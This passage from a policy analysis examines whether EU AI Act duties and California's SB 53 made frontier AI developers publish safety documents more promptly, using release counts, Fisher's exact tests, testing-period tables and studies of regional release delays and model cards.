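| EU duties, 2 August 2025 | 6 of 11 (55%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 0.26 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 0.21 |
| SB 53, 1 January 2026 | 13 of 18 (72%) | 11 of 17 (65%) | 0.72 | 11 of 16 (69%) | 10 of 16 (63%) | 1.00 |
| EU fines, 2 August 2026 | 20 of 29 (69%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 1.00 | 17 of 26 (65%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 1.00 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Take the first date, for all developers. Eleven of the 35 releases had gaps, and five of those gaps came before 2 August 2025. Suppose the date made no difference and the gaps fell at random. The chance that exactly k of them would fall among the 11 early releases is then

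P(k) = C(11, k) × C(24, 11 − k) / C(35, 11)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. On average, between three and four gaps would fall there, and the chance of five or more is 0.21. The test also adds the outcomes in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely as the real one (here, one early gap or none), which brings p to 0.26. Chance alone would therefore produce a difference this large about a quarter of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

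With so few releases, the test was unlikely to give a clear answer. Developers were prompt with 6 of the 11 earlier releases, so they would have had to be prompt with at least 22 of the 24 later ones to bring p below 0.05. The test also assumes that releases are independent, and they aren't. For example, once OpenAI had worked out how to write an addendum in September 2025, it could reuse the format in November and December.

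The codes themselves involve judgement. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes documentation as scattered across white papers, model cards, system cards, code repositories and blog posts, so two careful people could disagree about which one was the first safety document. Three cases show how much this matters:

- GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, so one could reasonably drop it. The p-value for the EU date then rises to 0.43.
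- Google DeepMind has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro in its index, and explains in a footnote that it released the model only as an experimental one. If that was a major release, it adds a gap to the early period, and p falls to 0.16.
- If restricted launches don't count as releases, Gemini 4 Argon becomes prompt and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber drops out. That gives 0.11.

The difference is not statistically convincing under any of these coding choices, but readers who prefer different sets of codes could reach noticeably different interpretations.

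The totals for each developer are more informative:

| Developer | Prompt before 2 August 2025 | Prompt since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 of 6 | 10 of 11 |
| Google | 1 of 2 | 5 of 8 |
| Anthropic | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| xAI | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Meta | – | 1 of 2 |

Without OpenAI, the share of releases with prompt documents barely changes, from 3 of 5 (60%) before the EU date to 8 of 13 (62%) after it, so any explanation of the overall change has to account for OpenAI. After releasing o3-pro in June 2025 with only o3's system card, the company was prompt with every coded release until GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Short addenda probably made this easier. In spring 2025 OpenAI had mostly published either a full system card or nothing, but by September it could cover a minor release in seven pages. The addenda don't explain why OpenAI wanted to be more punctual.

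A yes-or-no count also doesn't show that late documents now come sooner. The three late documents from before August 2025 were published 22, 23 and 42 days after release, and the four since then took 6, 7, 13 and 20 days. These figures leave out two releases in each period that never got a document of their own.

### Deadlines and frameworks

The best evidence that the law explains the timing comes from safety frameworks. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

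Some of the dates are hard to explain without the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called the company the first major AI developer to explain how it would comply. xAI's framework is dated 31 December, the day before the law took effect.

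Anthropic's framework describes how the company assesses and limits the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of sabotage or loss of control by AI. It also covers how Anthropic sorts models into tiers for these risks, protects them from theft and responds to incidents. Anthropic had already had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and kept it as a separate voluntary policy for practices that go beyond the law or differ from it. A company would be unlikely to write a second framework for the same models unless a law required one.

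However, the first frameworks predate the laws. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces them to September 2023. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, a little over half the number that had promised, and Mistral was not among them. The deadlines seem to have led companies to lengthen existing frameworks more than to publish new ones. The index's reviewers were also unimpressed by the additions, since the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

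Release documents show no similar cluster around the start of SB 53, but Anthropic's case for the law doesn't depend on one. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, arguing that without such a law developers "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Requiring every covered developer to publish removes the competitive advantage of disclosing less. In December, Anthropic added that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning these practices as models improved or competition grew.

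On this view, 2026 should be compared with what would have happened without SB 53, rather than with 2025. The law could then have succeeded even if the record did not improve between the two years. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what 2026 would have been like without the law, and almost any result short of a collapse would fit the explanation.

According to the institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached certain danger levels, and some of them cited what competitors were doing. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety documents but not to pause, and publication has roughly held up. This rough comparison fits Anthropic's argument, but pausing is a much bigger sacrifice for a company than writing a report, so one would expect companies to back away from the pause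 pledges first regardless of the law.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. It wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did, so the law would require little change from Anthropic and oblige less punctual rivals to catch up.

### Public criticism

Criticism could explain the improvement of 2025, but SB 53 came too late to do so. OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, which no law required, in May 2025, a month after it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the hub as a response to claims that the company wasn't taking safety seriously. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler had told TechCrunch (2025) that transparency norms were "ultimately voluntary", and that each company could decide whether and when to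 publish a card.

Google changed quickly too. It published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card 22 days after release, but it very probably published Deep Think's framework results on release day. xAI launched Grok 4 in July with no safety document, and Fortune (2025) wrote that it "appears to be breaking from industry standards". The company published its first model card the next month. Reporters could accuse xAI of breaking a standard only because most of its competitors were already following one.

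After critics complained that Llama 4's model card was thin, Meta published a very long report on Muse Spark. But the report probably came out 20 days after the model, and critics had already complained about late publication at Google and OpenAI.

Criticism explains less of what happened later. OpenAI released o3-pro without its own card in June 2025, after months of complaints about deep research and GPT-4.1. The British lawmakers' letter to Google came out at the end of August, so it can't explain the Deep Think card of 1 August. Google had received more bad publicity over lateness than any other developer, yet it was late again with the upgraded Deep Think in February 2026 and with Gemini 4 Argon that autumn. When the Midas Project challenged the February release, Google answered with assurances, and two months later it loosened the rule the group had cited.

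Press attention may explain why most of the gaps since August 2025 are for smaller releases, such as a longer-thinking mode or a security tool for selected customers. Reporters cover flagship launches, so a missing card is embarrassing for the developer. Fewer reporters will notice when a smaller release has no card.

### Faster releases and shorter tests

Competition ought to make documents later, because a developer in a hurry has less time to test and to write. The pace has certainly increased. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases by seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between one release and the next fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto points out that much of this comes from more companies joining in, but the two leaders also sped up individually:

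| Average days between flagship releases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |

The list isn't perfect. Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since Llama 4, which overlooks Muse Spark.

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an appropriate period for most evaluations of systemic risk. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, that is almost the whole time between flagship releases. A company can test one model while it finishes another, but its staff and outside testers get little rest between evaluations.

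In practice, outside testers have usually had less than four weeks. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and testers have disclosed:

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
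| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Outside testing of GPT-4o appears to have run for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

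These figures are tentative because the author compiled them with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only some by hand, and because many developers disclose no testing period. The periods also don't shrink steadily, since METR had three times as long with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.5. But the figures agree with a Financial Times report, quoted in EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, that OpenAI had started giving testers a few days for evaluations that once took weeks or months.

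Competition seems to have shortened testing without delaying the documents. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI roughly halved the gaps between their releases, and OpenAI published its documents more punctually. A company under pressure can fairly easily meet a publication date by testing for less time or by writing less, as Google did with its brief cards in early 2026. Documentation lag alone does not measure testing time or document length.

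Competition could also favour prompt documents if customers insist on them. *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (National Law Review, 2026) predicts that the new disclosure documents will change contracts with AI suppliers and the checks that companies run before they buy. A supplier without a card might then lose a sale. But this is a forecast, and the Illinois reports it partly rests on aren't due until 2028. The known cases suggest otherwise, since OpenAI sold GPT-4.1 for a month with no published safety results and Cursor offered Grok 4.5 to its users six days before xAI's card appeared. If buyers demand documents because the law has made them standard, that demand is partly an effect of the law.

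### Stronger models, more testing

Another possibility is that developers publish on time because their models have become dangerous enough that they have to do the safety work anyway. OpenAI's and Google's own frameworks require tests and safeguards before the release of a model that may reach a dangerous level. By launch day the company has test results, an internal argument for releasing the model and a list of safeguards, so turning these into a public card takes little extra work.

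In May 2026, *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) described the US government as moving towards mandatory evaluation. In June, however, President Trump signed an order that made the arrangement voluntary, asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had finished its testing framework by the beginning of August and was keeping it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose whether a company took part. Sam Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive".

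A developer that gives a model to government testers a month before release must have nearly finished it by then, which leaves time to write a card. Astra's card came out on release day, which fits this explanation, but Argon's was very probably late even though Google was also taking part in voluntary government testing.

Federal testing in this form also began too late to explain 2025, but risk began rising early enough. OpenAI's biology rating went from just short of high risk in February to high risk with GPT-5 in August, midway through the company's improvement. Rising risk is a good explanation for some of what OpenAI published, such as the separate biology tests of GPT-5 Pro and the full card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

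Rising risk is a poor explanation for when developers publish safety documents. If greater danger led them to publish promptly, the most dangerous releases should have the best record. But the releases without a prompt safety document since August 2025 include a more powerful reasoning mode, OpenAI's strongest version of GPT-5.4, a model built to find software flaws, and a Google model that may have been approaching critical levels in two areas. Rising risk seems mainly to have changed who gets a model first.

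### Habits older than the laws

Perhaps there was little to explain, because Anthropic already published promptly and hardly changed. systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, a wiki page, lists a card for every Claude model from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, apart from one small model. It doesn't give the cards' dates, but two can be checked against the wiki's release dates, and both match. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is dated 17 February, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June.

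These are smaller models, so they stay out of the count, but they make it more likely that Anthropic was also prompt with the flagships whose cards have no confirmed date. Eight of those flagships were generally released after August 2025. Counting them all as prompt would raise the later share from 75% to 81%, even though Anthropic had not become any more punctual. The share can therefore rise, and look like an effect of the law, simply because a company that was already prompt releases more models.

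OpenAI published documents for its biggest releases promptly before the laws too, and its record improved because it began to document minor releases. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, as it stood in November 2026, lists documents for an image classifier, a specialised cybersecurity model and a routine update to GPT-6 Luna. Most of the entries have no date, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI published on time. But its coverage has widened, since it once released GPT-4.1 with no card and now writes one for a classifier.

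### Timing at the legal dates

Safety documents began to appear more promptly in 2025 shortly before the EU duties took effect. Grok 4, on 9 July, was the last coded release that year without a prompt safety document. Every later one had one, including ChatGPT agent on 17 July and Deep Think on 1 August. Companies had known the deadline well in advance and received the final Code of Practice on 10 July, so the timing fits firms preparing for the duties. It also fits a response to bad press that spring, and the dates alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

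When SB 53 took effect, the share of prompt releases fell from 72% to 65%. Part of the drop came from Meta and xAI, which had one coded release between them before 2026 and four afterwards. The share also fell among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from 13 of 17 releases to 9 of 13.

Many of the gaps in 2026 were in places where the law is vague or may not apply, such as longer-thinking modes and restricted launches. Without any releases of those two kinds, developers published promptly for 12 of 16 releases before SB 53 and 10 of 12 since. That rise from 75% to 83% is consistent with the law having an effect, but if one more of the 12 had been late, there would have been no rise. Developers may have obeyed SB 53 fairly well for ordinary new models while becoming less careful about everything else.

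Some companies may also have doubted that the law would last. On 11 December 2025, three weeks before it took effect, President Trump issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI. In a February 2026 Broadband Breakfast article, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, Scott Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law's effect. The 17 coded releases from 2026 don't settle the question either.

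Nothing visible happened when the Commission gained its power to fine in August 2026, though only six coded releases came after that date.

### How far regulation changes releases

Regulation has changed developers' behaviour in another respect, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026). The paper covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares when each became available in the United States, the EU and the UK, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

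| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |

The authors found 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting EU and UK cases separately. They tentatively attribute 56 of them (82%) mainly to regulation. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

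These companies do respond to rules, sometimes by keeping a product out of a market for months. Claude 3 Opus reached European users of Anthropic's web app 71 days after American users, while it was the highest-performing model on one widely used index. But the rules were mostly about data protection. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the GovAI study, singled out the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (quoted in Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release.

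That finding rests on a dataset that covers only ten months of the AI Act's duties for these models and none of the period in which the Commission can impose fines. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* that the researchers urged caution. Their report has not been formally peer reviewed, and a company could mislead anyone who relies on public sources by publicly blaming regulation for a product that wasn't ready.

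Even so, the contrast makes sense. A company that may have trained a model unlawfully on personal data can't fix that in a week, so it delays the launch. But once a developer has tested its model, it can write the report the AI Act's Code asks for by launch day, or take the extra 15 business days. The absence of delays is therefore consistent with developers meeting the EU deadline easily, but equally consistent with their missing it, since outsiders can't see the reports.

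The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the rules apply. If enforcement matters that much, one would expect developers to have taken the AI Act more seriously once fines were possible, and to take SB 53 more seriously after California's first penalty. The record so far shows no sign of the first effect, since developers were most punctual in the year when the Commission had no power to punish them.

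GovAI also found that delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. For restricted models, however, GovAI suspects that American national security concerns may now limit Europeans' access more than European regulation does.

### Public and confidential duties

SB 53 should influence public documents more than the EU rules do, because the EU rules have developers report mainly to regulators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted.

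In the count, developers became more punctual around the time the EU's confidential reporting duty began, but did not improve further when California's public one did. This does not show that confidential reports work better, because OpenAI and Google had already improved by the time California's law took effect, leaving it less to correct. Any EU effect would also have been indirect, as the EU terms in Google's Gemini 3 Pro documents suggest.

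The summary of training content, the only document the EU requires developers to publish for these models, gives a more direct test. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 missing when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. If those 59 were all that were due, a third were missing a year after the duty began. Many of the published summaries were incomplete. Most providers disclosed using Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, but not which version, so readers could not work out which pages were in the training data.

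A duty to publish is easier for outsiders to check, which may be its main advantage. The lab could publish a count of missing summaries on enforcement day, but nobody outside the Commission could do the same for Model Reports.

### Models outside the law

If safety documents were also published more promptly in 2026 for models that SB 53 doesn't cover, the law would be a weaker explanation. No releases from Mistral or the Chinese developers have been coded, so the direct comparison isn't possible, but developers clearly document many models without being required to.

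*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 (75.2%) included some safety-specific information. Very few models of any kind had by then passed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations, so the law can't account for most of those cards or for the near-universal custom of publishing them.

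The custom doesn't guarantee much detail about safety, however. The study counted safety-related words and fields, so a card could qualify with a sentence or two, and the information was often buried in general instructions for using the model. The study is also a single snapshot with no release dates, so it can't show whether developers began publishing more promptly.

Google's index shows a similar pattern within one company. By early November 2026 it listed cards for image generators, audio models, robotics models and the small open Gemma models. Most of these are probably well below California's threshold, and Google was already publishing cards for small models in early 2025. The AI Accountability Lab found that Mistral had separate training summaries for models within the same family, which often differed in important technical and legal details. Mistral evidently publishes some of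 what a law requires. The EU doesn't require it to publish a safety report, so it is unknown whether it would do so under a similar duty.

### The slowest developers

The law is a more plausible explanation for xAI than for OpenAI or Google. xAI's delays shrank from six weeks to a day at most, and criticism is an unlikely cause because the company has shown little interest in its critics. It didn't answer Fortune's questions in July 2025 about whether a card for Grok 4 existed. In 2026 it didn't return the Future of Life Institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition of the institute's index. But it had its framework ready in time for SB 53.

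Even in this case, the timing doesn't fully fit the legal explanation, because the improvement began before California had a law. xAI's punctuality is also weak evidence about the quality of its safety work. The institute's experts found nothing in the company's procedures that connected a failed threshold to a decision about release.

Meta's improvement came entirely while SB 53 was in force, but the company had also just built a new research unit, whose first report was likely to be its slowest. Two coded releases are too few to tell whether Meta was responding to the law or the new team was getting better at its job.
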